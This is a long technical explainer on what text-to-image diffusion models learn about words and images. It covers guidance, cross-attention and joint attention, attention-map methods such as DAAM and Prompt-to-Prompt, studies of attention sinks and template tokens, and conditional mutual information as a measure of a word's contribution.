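# What text-to-image models learn about words and images, and why their response to a change is hard to predict

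## What does a text-to-image model learn, and what would it mean to know it?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It is a conditional generative model, which means it produces outputs from a learned probability distribution that depends on an input. In the early 2020s, diffusion models became the most common kind of text-to-image model. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Training and testing show that text-to-image models produce pictures that fit their prompts, but reveal much less about which word a model has tied to which part of a picture, or how the picture will change if someone changes a word or alters something inside the model.

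### Learning a distribution by removing noise

The prompt "a red cube on a blue ball" fits many pictures. The cube may be glass or painted wood, the ball may lie on grass, and the light may come from either side. A conditional distribution, written p(image | prompt), assigns each possible image a probability (strictly, a density) given the prompt. The probability is higher for pictures like those that people caption in such words, and close to zero for a photograph of a horse. A different prompt gives a different distribution over the same set of images. Generating a picture means drawing one sample from the distribution for the given prompt.

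A diffusion model learns this distribution indirectly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out the training loop in a few lines, for images with class labels; captions work the same way. The program takes an image x and its caption c, draws random noise ε, picks a noise level and mixes the two:

z = αx + σε, with α² + σ² = 1

A neural network, the denoiser, receives the mixture z, the noise level and the caption. It returns an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z, c), where θ stands for the network's weights. The program adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error ‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε‖² and moves on to the next image.

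An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, because x = (z − σε)/α. When the noise is heavy, many clean images could have produced the same z, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. A caption narrows the possibilities, so the average for "a red cube on a blue ball" should be reddish above and bluish below, whereas the average without a caption is closer to a featureless blur.

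Training strengthens any use of a word that lowers the denoiser's error on average over the training set, and it gives the denoiser no other reason to use words. Nothing in the formula requires "red" to affect only the cube. If cubes in the training pictures mostly stand on tables, the word "cube" may also make a table appear. If "hospital" already makes a bed likely, the word "bed" can lower the error only a little further.

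A noise remover can generate images because, as Ho and Salimans note, its trained output approximates −σ∇log p(z | c), which gives the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable under the caption. Following that direction from pure noise, in small enough steps and with a perfect denoiser, yields samples from the learned distribution. Many newer models instead predict a "velocity" along a straight line between image and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this objective amounts to noise prediction with a different emphasis on the noise levels, so the term "denoiser" covers both.

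### One prompt, from text to picture

Before a model generates an image, software splits "a red cube on a blue ball" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns them into one vector per token. The encoder is a neural network that mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "cube" can carry some information about "red", and deleting "red" can change the vectors of the remaining words. Esser and colleagues, like many others, use pretrained encoders and keep them frozen, so training the denoiser doesn't change them.

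Image generation starts with a grid of noise, which a random number generator produces from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the same model gives the same picture, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so a researcher can change one thing and compare the results. The model usually works on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that encodes the image, instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind the Stable Diffusion models, in which a separately trained autoencoder compresses images into latents for the diffusion model.

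The denoiser must now bring text and image together. Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks its representation of the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again, and added cross-attention layers to it:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each image position supplies a query vector (a row of Q), and each text token supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The layer takes the dot product of a position's query with every key and divides by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For example, a position in the upper half of the picture might give "cube" a weight of 0.5 and "red" 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over the other tokens (invented figures). The weights from all positions to all tokens make up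 an attention map. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a design with these layers at several resolutions of the U-Net, so a single word has many maps, which can differ.

At each step the sampler normally runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without. It can do so because Ho and Salimans discard the caption at random during training, so that one network learns both tasks. The sampler then combines the two estimates:

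ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z, c) − w · ε_θ(z)

This method is called guidance, and w is its strength. Suppose that at one point of the grid the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. With w = 4, the sampler uses 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.3, which is the unprompted value plus five times the difference the prompt made. Many developers adopted the method. *Generative Models* (2026), another textbook, lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series as models that use it.

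Guidance improves individual pictures but makes the set less varied. The model was trained to learn p(image | prompt), but a guided sampler draws from something narrower, so what the user sees differs from what the model learned. Ho and Salimans point out that the combined estimate need not correspond to the gradient of any probability. Anyone studying guided pictures is therefore studying the denoiser and the sampling rule together.

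The sampler subtracts part of the estimated noise, feeds the result back in and repeats. Rombach and colleagues reported that runs at the time used 25 to 1,000 steps. A run of 50 steps with guidance needs 100 passes through the denoiser. Each step starts from the output of the one before, so an early difference can grow. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. If the process has worked, the image shows a red cube on a blue ball.

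### From cross-attention to joint attention

Cross-attention passes information only from text to image, so each layer receives the same text vectors and updates only the image representation. Esser and colleagues judged this fixed text representation "not ideal" and built the multimodal diffusion transformer, which puts text tokens and image patches into a single sequence. It uses separate weights for text and image but one attention operation for both, called joint attention. Every image position can draw on every word and every other image position, and every word can draw on the image. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats this design as standard for current models, in contrast to the earlier U-Nets.

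The change affects any attempt to trace a word through the model. In a U-Net, the vector for "cube" is the same at every layer and every step, but in a joint-attention model it starts as a word and then takes in information from the half-finished picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies requested things that fail to appear in the image, uses the clues that text vectors hold about the current state of the picture. A strong attention weight on the "cube" token deep in a joint-attention model therefore applies to a mixture of word and image.

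In cross-attention, the weights over the text always sum to one, but in joint attention the text shares that total with the image. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) counts 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so if a position spread its attention evenly, all the text tokens together would receive 7.5 per cent. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) argues that this imbalance weakens the influence of the prompt and can produce a layout that does not match the text. However, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* also found that the part of the joint attention map linking image and text can serve much as cross-attention did in older models.

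### The problem and its two halves

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in the abstract of *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (ICLR 2024) that the relationships a diffusion model learns are opaque, so it is hard to tell which words the model has linked to which regions of a picture, or to foresee what an intervention will do.

Knowing what a model associates with a word is different from knowing how changing that word will change the image. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers took a photograph of a woman in a hospital, with a caption that mentioned the bed, and had Stable Diffusion 2.1 regenerate it with "bed" left out of the prompt, but the bed stayed. A model can associate "bed" with the right region of the picture even though the word has no effect in this prompt, where the hospital setting is enough to produce a bed. The paper's remedy is to measure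 what a word adds once the other words are known. Conversely, if swapping "red" for "green" changes both the cube and the background, the experimenter has seen the effect of one intervention but still does not know what the model associates with "red".

"Intervention" covers three different acts. The first, a prompt intervention, removes, adds or swaps words in the prompt and keeps everything else fixed, including the seed. It requires no access to the model's internals and affects only that run.

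An experimenter can also leave the prompt alone and change activations, the numbers that the network computes during a run, for example by adding a vector at one layer or switching off one attention head (an ablation). In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for making such changes at chosen denoising steps and at sites including the text encoder, the denoiser, the latents and the decoder. In one trial, they used about a thousand examples of prompts with and without spectacles to train a small edit to the cross-attention activations of the model SDXL-Turbo, so that it would put spectacles on whoever the prompt named. The edit worked in the early, shrinking blocks of the U-Net for the lion Simba, but it worked best in the late, expanding blocks for Jack Sparrow and remained unreliable for some other prompts. The trial covered only a handful of prompts, but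 its results show that the right place to intervene can depend on the prompt.

The third act changes the weights, the stored numbers that training produced. The change is permanent and applies to every later prompt. Concept erasure, which alters a model so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, often works this way. Unlike the other two acts, changing the weights raises the worry that an edit meant to stop the model from drawing red cubes might also change how it draws tomatoes. Changes to activations and weights both count as internal interventions.

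Evidence from one kind of intervention does not carry over to another without further argument. Deleting the word "bed" does not remove the bed from the image, but that is no reason to expect the bed to remain if we ablated whichever attention heads produce beds.

### Why having the model is not the same as knowing it

A model can be opaque even when anyone can download it. Stable Diffusion's weights and code are public, and anyone can calculate the picture from the weights, prompt, seed and sampler. But doing that calculation is running the model. A prediction has to come before the run, or take much less computation, and it should hold for more than one case.

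Little of what a model has learned can be read directly from its weights. Esser and colleagues' largest model has 8 billion of them, and no single one is about cubes. The weights of Qwen-Image, a joint-attention model, are public, but they did not settle whether image positions draw on the words of the prompt afresh at every layer, as one might naturally guess. To find out, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, had to swap tokens between prompts, transplant attention heads from one run to another and block connections layer by layer. They concluded that the meaning of the prompt enters the image representation in the first layer, and that deeper layers mainly get it from somewhere other than the prompt's words.

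Being able to run the model at will is also not enough to know it, because each run shows the result for only one prompt and one seed. "A red cube on a blue ball" has seven words. If each could be replaced by any of 10,000 others, there would be 70,000 one-word swaps to try. Swapping two words at a time gives 2.1 billion prompts, even with a single seed. That is about half of the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Testing can therefore cover only a sample of prompts, and that sample is a safe guide to the rest only if similar prompts produce similar images. However, Prakash and colleagues observe that minimal changes to a prompt can produce dramatically different outputs.

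Knowing a model's response means being able to correctly predict it for some class of changes. A modest prediction, such as that deleting a particular word will leave the picture unchanged, is already useful, for instance to someone who edits photographs. More ambitiously, we could predict which region will change, or even what will appear there. A method may do well at the first kind of prediction and badly at the last, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is predictable without specifying the kind of prediction.

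### What current systems do with a prompt

By late 2026 the leading systems follow detailed prompts well. The examples in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which the company chose itself, include advertisements with exact wording, labelled diagrams and edits confined to one object. In one example, a user circles a striped vase in a kitchen photograph and asks for it to be cobalt blue. Both versions of the model recolour the vase, keep the dried stems in it and remove the circle.

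The vendor's warnings deserve more trust because they go against its interest. After the vase example, the guide tells users to compare the rest of the picture with the original for other changes. If part of an image must stay identical to the pixel, it advises pasting the approved edit into the original. For the previous generation, GPT Image 2.5, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide admits that the model may have difficulty placing elements precisely in layout-sensitive compositions.

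The 2.6 guide also includes a small intervention, in which OpenAI generated a paper-cut football scene from one prompt at three levels of "complexity", a setting for how much the model plans before it renders. At the low level, the trophy has a crown on it. At the medium level, it has a laurel wreath, and crests appear on the shirts. At the high level, the large "CHAMPIONS" sign has moved from the front of the team into the stands. It is hard to tell how much of this the setting caused, because OpenAI made one image per level and the guide's table of request settings includes no seed. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the differences. OpenAI does warn in the current edition of its *Image generation* guide that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes".

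Commercial systems make a clean experiment even harder, because the image model may not receive the prompt the user wrote. OpenAI states in its documentation that when a developer uses its image tool through one of its general models, that model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The sample request in the documentation is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal wears the scarf. In the sample revision, the otter wears it, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the picture has a "heartwarming style". A user who changes "orange" to "green" and gets a different picture cannot attribute the difference to that word, because the rewriting model may have changed other words too.

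The interface returns the revised text, so a user who checks it can see what changed. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page describes the same behaviour, and the same field for inspecting it, for some OpenAI image models on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI also has a separate interface that lets developers prompt the image model without going through a general model, though the planning stage remains.

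Outsiders cannot intervene on the internals of these products, because the interface exposes neither activations nor weights. The products can also generate images differently from the denoising process described above. OpenAI describes its image models before GPT Image 2 as first producing specialised image tokens, so findings about diffusion models may not apply to them.

For these reasons, most of the controlled evidence comes from open models such as Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image, where a researcher can fix the seed and choose the denoiser's input. Even with open models, researchers need to check what the denoiser receives. Qwen-Image's text encoder wraps each prompt in a fixed chat format, and Li and colleagues found that five tokens of that format reach the denoiser along with the user's words. The prompt "An apple" therefore reaches it as seven tokens, only two of which the user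 typed.

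## Do attention maps show which words shape which parts of an image?

Attention maps usually lie over the right object, but they don't reliably show which words shaped it. Researchers have made these maps from a model's attention weights since 2022. In 2026, researchers masked tokens or swapped parts of the network and found that a token can receive a lot of attention without much effect on what the picture depicts. They also found that information about an object's identity can reach the image through tokens other than the word that names it.

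### Adding up the maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, made a heat map for each word of a prompt from the attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with different learned weights, and every head produces a new map at every denoising step. Their method, DAAM, enlarges all of a word's maps to the size of the picture and adds them up:

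D_k(x, y) = Σ M_k(x, y), over all heads, layers and steps

Here M_k(x, y) is the weight that position (x, y) gives to word k in one of the enlarged maps. To get a sharp outline, the researchers kept only the positions where the total was at least a set fraction of its highest value. A fraction of 40 per cent worked best overall.

To test DAAM's outlines, the researchers generated 100 pictures from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and hand-traced the objects named in the prompts. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area that either covers. On COCO's 80 object classes, DAAM scored 64.8 per cent. A mask over the entire picture scored 20.4 and the best unsupervised segmentation model 35.8, though DAAM had the advantage of starting from the prompt. Models trained on labelled outlines scored between 79 and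 84. When the researchers swapped nouns between captions to create unlikely scenes, DAAM still scored 60.8, so its success does not depend on familiar combinations of objects.

Human raters scored the maps for other kinds of word on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". The scores exclude words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the".

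In both tests, a map succeeds if it lies over what the word describes. Tang and colleagues wanted to make a stronger claim, about which parts of a picture each word influences most. One way to find out is to change the word and compare the pictures, but in their pilot experiments even minor changes gave very different pictures, so they used attention instead. The map was a substitute for an intervention, and its good segmentation scores do not show that it predicts the result of one.

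### Holding the maps fixed

Earlier that year, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) had intervened on the maps so that people could edit a generated picture by editing its prompt. Without this method, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in Google's model Imagen gave a cake of a completely different shape, even with the same seed. The method runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step it replaces the new run's attention maps with those from the old run but keeps the new prompt's value vectors, so a layer computes M_old V_new instead of M_new V_new. The new image shows a pumpkin cake with the same shape and position as the original cake.

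Holding the maps fixed for the entire run can prevent the requested change. In one example, the prompt asked for a car instead of a bicycle, but the picture still showed a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore stop using the old maps after the early steps, which determine the layout. They can also multiply one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, which makes a ball more or less fluffy or changes the amount of snow on a mountain.

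This is better evidence than an overlap score because the researchers changed the maps and the layout changed with them, but it is evidence only about layout. Pumpkins appeared wherever the old picture had lemons, even in the background, because the map controls where a value vector goes and the value vector supplies what goes there. Swapping a word this way also replaces every word's map at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weight on any one word. Scaling a single word's map does isolate that effect, but Hertz and colleagues show this only in example pictures and don't measure how often it works.

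Tang and colleagues used the same technique to study adjectives. They held the maps fixed and changed "rusty" in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" to "metallic" and then "wooden". The shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel. The map for "rusty" had already spread far beyond the shovel, as adjective maps often do. In pictures from 1,000 COCO prompts, an adjective's map covered 78 per cent of its noun's map on average, while the noun's map covered only 62 per cent of the adjective's. Here a broad map did go with a broad effect, although the researchers tested the effect on only three prompts.

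### Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention map shows the weights but leaves out the value vectors that they multiply. At one image position, the output of one head is

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the weights m sum to one and each v is a token's value vector.

If a token has attention weight m and value v, and r is the weighted average of all the other tokens' values, then the attention output is o = mv + (1 − m)r. When the token is masked, the softmax shares its weight among the others, so the output becomes r, a change of m(r − v). Setting the token's value vector to zero without changing its weight instead changes the output by −mv.

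Suppose the token's weight m is 0.6 and the values are single numbers, with r = 1. If v is 0, the output is 0.4. Zeroing the value changes nothing, but masking raises the output to 1 because the token was only diluting the others. If v is 1, the output is 1. Masking changes nothing, but zeroing the value lowers the output to 0.4. The weight is 0.6 in both cases, yet in each case two reasonable ways of removing the token lead to opposite conclusions about whether it affects the output.

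Because attention weights must sum to one, a head that has nothing relevant to add at some position still has to put its weight somewhere. A token with a small value can be useful here because it can take a large weight while adding little to the output. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives far more attention than its meaning would explain.

A token may also be dispensable because another token carries the same information. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded entire prompts, then replaced some of the vectors with those of blank tokens before generating a picture. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. In 339 prompts, mainly with the joint-attention model FLUX-schnell, they removed every token that could not produce its concept alone. Of the pictures that had matched their prompts,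 98 per cent still did, and the overall share of failures fell from 16.5 to 13 per cent. An attention map doesn't show this redundancy, because an image position can put a lot of weight on "Bridge" even when "Gate" already supplies the same information.

A word can also affect the image through another word's token, because the text encoder sometimes moves information between tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that in 11 per cent of 15,950 pairs of items in prompts, one item had picked up the other's meaning. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table. The attention map for "pool" could then match the pool table closely, even though the model would not have drawn it without the word "table".

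The blank tokens that pad a short prompt to a fixed length can also affect the image. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six models by replacing the vectors of either the prompt or the padding. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, which use cross-attention, did not use the padding. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which use joint attention, the padding had no useful content when it came out of the text encoder but gained information during denoising. Without it, FLUX often missed key details. Heat maps for the words alone would leave out the padding's contribution.

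A word may also have its whole effect in an early layer and receive little attention afterwards, because each layer adds its output to what an image position already holds. DAAM adds up attention across all the layers, which can make such a word look unimportant.

### Five template tokens in Qwen-Image

In Qwen-Image, most of the attention from image positions to text can go to tokens the user never typed. In a July 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured this on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts that tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. They found that 76 per cent of the attention went to the five chat-template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. With longer prompts of about 82 tokens, the template's share was 29 per cent, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt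 token. On GenEval prompts, the share was 92 per cent in FLUX.2, which has 33 template tokens, and 67 per cent in Krea-2-Turbo.

The template tokens contain almost no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and inserted the average into 40 others. Most pictures barely changed, with a median similarity to the originals of 0.99 out of 1. A few changed drastically, and some of those became a portrait of a person, which the model also produces for an empty prompt. Guidance mostly restored the intended object.

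Inside the denoiser, the same tokens take on information about the object. To find out where it comes from, the researchers blocked attention in more and more layers while the model drew an apple. The apple stayed when they stopped the template tokens from attending to the words of the prompt, but when they stopped those tokens from attending to the image, it disappeared once the block covered the first two layers. They infer that the first layer passes the object's identity from the prompt to the image, and that the template tokens pick it up from the image in the second layer. They also infer that image positions in deeper layers draw on the template tokens to keep it.

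They also ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of attention heads from the banana run into the apple run, a few heads at a time. If the model determined the object in the image by attending to the prompt's words at every layer, copying the heads that put the most weight on those words should turn the apple into a banana soonest. Copying those heads first produced no banana, and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. When the researchers started with the heads that put the least weight on the prompt, copying about 18 per cent of the model's 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana.

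This result is a serious problem for a DAAM-style map of Qwen-Image, because the heads that would contribute most to the map for "apple" are the ones that failed to transfer the object. It is weaker evidence that the template tokens hold the object, because a head that puts little weight on the prompt may attend to other parts of the image rather than the template, and the transplant also copied the image's own queries, keys and values. In an appendix, Li and colleagues swapped one group of tokens at a time. Swapping the template tokens soon spoiled the apple, whereas swapping the prompt's words left it almost unchanged until the swap covered nearly all the layers. Neither swap produced a banana. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's words, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity.

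The layers involved also suggest that the template tokens probably help to maintain an object more than they determine which object appears. Transplanting only the selected heads in the first ten layers was enough to flip the object cleanly, yet attention to the template tokens does not reach half its later level until layer 11. For the transplants, the researchers used a version of the model distilled to run in two steps and ran only one of them, but they got similar results with other prompt pairs and with FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

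Li and colleagues then switched off heads for the last 80 per cent of the denoising steps and compared GenEval scores:

| Heads switched off | How the researchers chose them | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1 |
| 288 | Most weight on the prompt's words | 75.5 |
| 288 | Most weight on the template | 69.6 |
| 288 | At random | 51.3 |
| 360 | Most weight on the prompt's words | 74.7 |

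Switching off 360 heads, a quarter of the total, saved 20 per cent of the attention computation but lowered the result by 1.4 points. Li and colleagues overstate this finding when they call the heads that process the prompt "causally inert", because all the heads stayed on during the early steps, when the model determines the object, and a score that predicts human preferences fell from 9.56 to 8.76.

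The low score for random selection shows that switching off random heads did much more harm than switching off the heads that attend most to the template. This is probably because a random choice includes heads through which image positions attend to one another. Elsewhere in the study, switching off even a small fraction of those heads broke the picture into incoherent patches. A map of attention to text therefore hardly shows some of the heads that a picture depends on most.

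### Removing the sinks from Stable Diffusion 3

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) tested whether a model needs its attention sinks, the tokens that receive the most attention. Wu and Summa masked the top token in each head at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3. Nearly every sink was a text token. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, the top token received about 9.5 per cent of a head's attention.

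Wu and Summa generated each picture with and without the mask from the same seed and compared how well it matched the prompt. Their main measure, CLIP-T, is the similarity between prompt and picture as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Over the 553 GenEval prompts, masking the top token in layer 12 changed CLIP-T by −0.0005 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). Typical scores are around 0.33. Masking in three layers at once, or masking five tokens per head, also kept the change within the 0.002 that they treat as negligible. Tests with a separate model that answers questions about images showed no loss either.

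The pictures themselves changed a good deal. To test whether this was specific to sinks, Wu and Summa also masked the same number of random tokens. They measured the visual difference from the original with LPIPS, where 0 means no difference. Masking the top token gave 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 from masking a random one. With five tokens masked, the figures were 0.436 and 0.104, a ratio of about four.

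This comparison used 64 prompts and a harsher procedure that masked the same tokens in every head. In the main experiment, which masked each head's own top token, the visual difference was 0.189. The "six times" figure and the result on 553 prompts therefore come from different interventions. Wu and Summa also checked CLIP-T on 64 prompts while masking up to 50 tokens, and it still did not drop measurably. A score trained on human preferences fell more than under random masking once they masked ten or more tokens.

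Many pictures can fit the same prompt, and the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 seem to affect which of them the model draws much more than whether the picture fits. That is a large effect for anyone who wants to keep a particular picture intact, but CLIP-T would not detect it. CLIP-T might also miss finer mistakes, such as a colour on the wrong object. Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not its object detector, and they limit their claim accordingly.

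They also replaced value vectors and found no effect. However, they seem to have done this for the first token in the sequence, which is almost never the sink in this model, so the result is weak evidence about the values of the real sinks.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Li and colleagues found that the most-attended tokens help to preserve an object's identity, while Wu and Summa found that a model can lose such tokens and still match its prompt. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

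| | Li and colleagues | Wu and Summa |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| Text encoder | Vision-language model with a chat template | CLIP and T5, without a chat template |
| Most-attended text tokens | Template tokens | Not identified |
| Intervention | Swapped heads or whole groups of tokens, or blocked attention across successive layers | Masked one or a few tokens in one or three layers |
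| Outcome | Whether an apple stayed an apple; GenEval score after pruning | CLIP-T, preference scores and visual difference |

The size of the intervention probably explains much of the disagreement. If an experimenter masks one token in one layer, the model can still get the same information from other tokens and layers. It has far fewer other sources when a whole group of tokens is replaced in layer after layer.

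The text encoders may matter less than they seem to. Stable Diffusion 3 has no template tokens, but its padding takes on information during denoising, according to the *Padding Tone* experiments. A GenEval prompt has about eight tokens and the model has room for 333, so most of its text positions are padding. Wu and Summa did not establish which tokens their sinks were, but some may be padding tokens that do a similar job to Qwen-Image's template.

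A study from October 2026 makes it possible to test part of this explanation, because it applies several interventions to the same models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, a different group from the Qwen-Image researchers, examined the diffusion models FLUX.1 and Z-Image along with Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model. Infinity-2B begins with a single token for the whole canvas and adds finer and finer grids, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The researchers selected the 50 heads in each model whose attention was most concentrated on a single token. They then penalised attention to the sinks, set the sinks' value vectors to zero, or switched the heads off. These are the average changes across four quality scores:

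| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise attention to sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Zero the sinks' values | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Switch off the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

In all three models, switching off a head did more damage than redirecting its attention. Studies that mask attention and studies that replace heads could therefore reach different conclusions, even about the same model.

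The October study also supports the idea that a sink matters most when nothing else carries its information. In FLUX.1, the researchers removed three frequent sinks for the entire run: an early text token, the last text position and a corner of the image. The GenEval score fell only from 67.1 to 64.8, and two of the other three scores rose slightly. In Infinity-2B, removing the first token cut the score from 64.6 to 11.4, but when they waited until the fourth grid to remove it, the score was 62.9. At the start, that token is the only part of the image the model has. By the fourth grid, the model has presumably copied what it needs into later tokens. A diffusion model such as FLUX.1 has a full grid of image positions from the first step and can draw on the prompt throughout.

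This does not settle what the template tokens do, because Li, Yang and colleagues did not test Qwen-Image and mostly identify sinks by position, which does not separate template tokens from words. Their evidence that sink-heavy heads are special is also thin. In Z-Image, switching off the 50 most concentrated heads lowered the GenEval score from 76.2 to 72.9, but switching off 50 random heads lowered it to 74.0. A more direct test would be to stop image positions from attending to Qwen-Image's template tokens in every layer and then score the pictures on GenEval. The July study instead blocked template tokens from attending to other tokens.

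### What attention maps are still good for

Attention maps can indicate that a picture is going wrong. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 per cent of the pictures when the maps for the two nouns overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36 per cent when they overlapped heavily. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses a small network to predict the quality of the final picture from the maps in the first few denoising steps, so a user can stop a bad run early. Such predictions only require that certain maps tend to precede certain results, so they don't establish whether attention also tracks the effect of removing a word.

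The maps also help to judge existing images. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) describes a method that uses them to score how well a caption fits an image. The method beat a large CLIP model by 5 per cent on one benchmark and 2.1 per cent on another, though some specialised matching models still did better. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents software for comparing the maps of different words step by step, for example to see whether two words compete for the same area.

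Attention maps are still best supported as a way to find an object in a picture, and newer methods do this better than a plain sum of the maps. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a method for joint-attention models, adds extra words that the user chooses, such as "sky". These words attend to the image but the image does not attend to them, so the picture stays the same. The method then compares each word's attention output with the output at each image position. These outputs include the value vectors, which an ordinary map leaves out. *MMDiff* (2026) adopts this approach, partly because averaging attention over every token, including articles and punctuation, blurs the location.

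Another way to sharpen a map is to choose which heads go into it. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how strongly they respond to words for a concept such as animals. On 100 pictures of animals, maps built from the 30 most relevant heads matched the animal's outline with an average overlap of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for DAAM and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The gain over DAAM is fragile, because using 20 or 40 heads gave a worse result than DAAM at the same threshold, and the researchers chose 30 by testing the options on the same set of animal prompts. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, so the heads clearly differ.

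Maps from selected heads can also separate two meanings of a word that a sum over all heads combines. Park and colleagues asked for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, and the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from the animal heads covered only the rodent, the map from the electronics heads covered only the device, and DAAM's map covered both. They did not switch any of these heads off, so the example shows where each group of heads attends but not whether it caused either mouse to appear.

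## How much does a word contribute once the other words are known?

A word can match an object in a picture and still be unnecessary, as "bed" was in the hospital photograph. Kong and colleagues therefore measured conditional mutual information, which is how much information a word adds about an image once the other words are known. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this measure predicted the effect of deleting a word somewhat better than attention did, but both were weak predictors.

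### Redundant words, and words that only work together

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between an image X and a word Y is the average amount by which knowing the word reduces uncertainty about the image:

I(X; Y) = average of log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)]

If a word makes an image twice as probable, the logarithm is 1. Conditional mutual information uses the same formula but takes the rest of the prompt, c, as known on both sides:

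I(X; Y | C) = average of log₂ [p(x | y, c) / p(x | c)]

Two invented cases show how far these quantities can differ. In the first, every caption describes the sky with either "day" and "sunlit" or "night" and "moonlit", and the two pairs are equally common. Either word in a pair is enough to determine whether the sky is light or dark, so each carries 1 bit. Once one is known, the other adds nothing.

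In the second case, every caption describes a person with a raised hand. One word specifies the hand, "left" or "right", and another specifies whether the person faces "towards" or "away from" the viewer. All four combinations are equally common. A raised left hand appears on the left of the picture if the person faces away, and on the right if the person faces the viewer. Each word alone carries 0 bits about which side the hand appears on, but carries 1 bit once the other word is known. Logicians call this relationship "exclusive or", or XOR.

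| | Words that agree | Words that only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Each word, given the other | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both words | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Result of deleting one word | No change | The side becomes a coin toss |
| Result of deleting both | The sky becomes a coin toss | The side becomes a coin toss |

Deleting both words from the first caption makes the sky random, but deleting either one alone has no effect, so testing one deletion at a time suggests that neither word matters. In the second caption, deleting either word loses the whole bit, so the two losses add up to 2 bits, twice what the words contain. Testing each word alone, instead of deleting it, leads to the opposite mistakes. Conditional mutual information has the same problem as deletion because it also keeps all the other words in place. If two words both have low values, it may be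 safe to delete either one but not both.

Deleting a word and generating one picture can also miss the word's effect by chance. If the deletion makes the hand equally likely to appear on either side, about half of all seeds will still produce it on the original side. Mutual information describes the whole distribution of pictures, of which one run is a single sample.

### From denoising error to information

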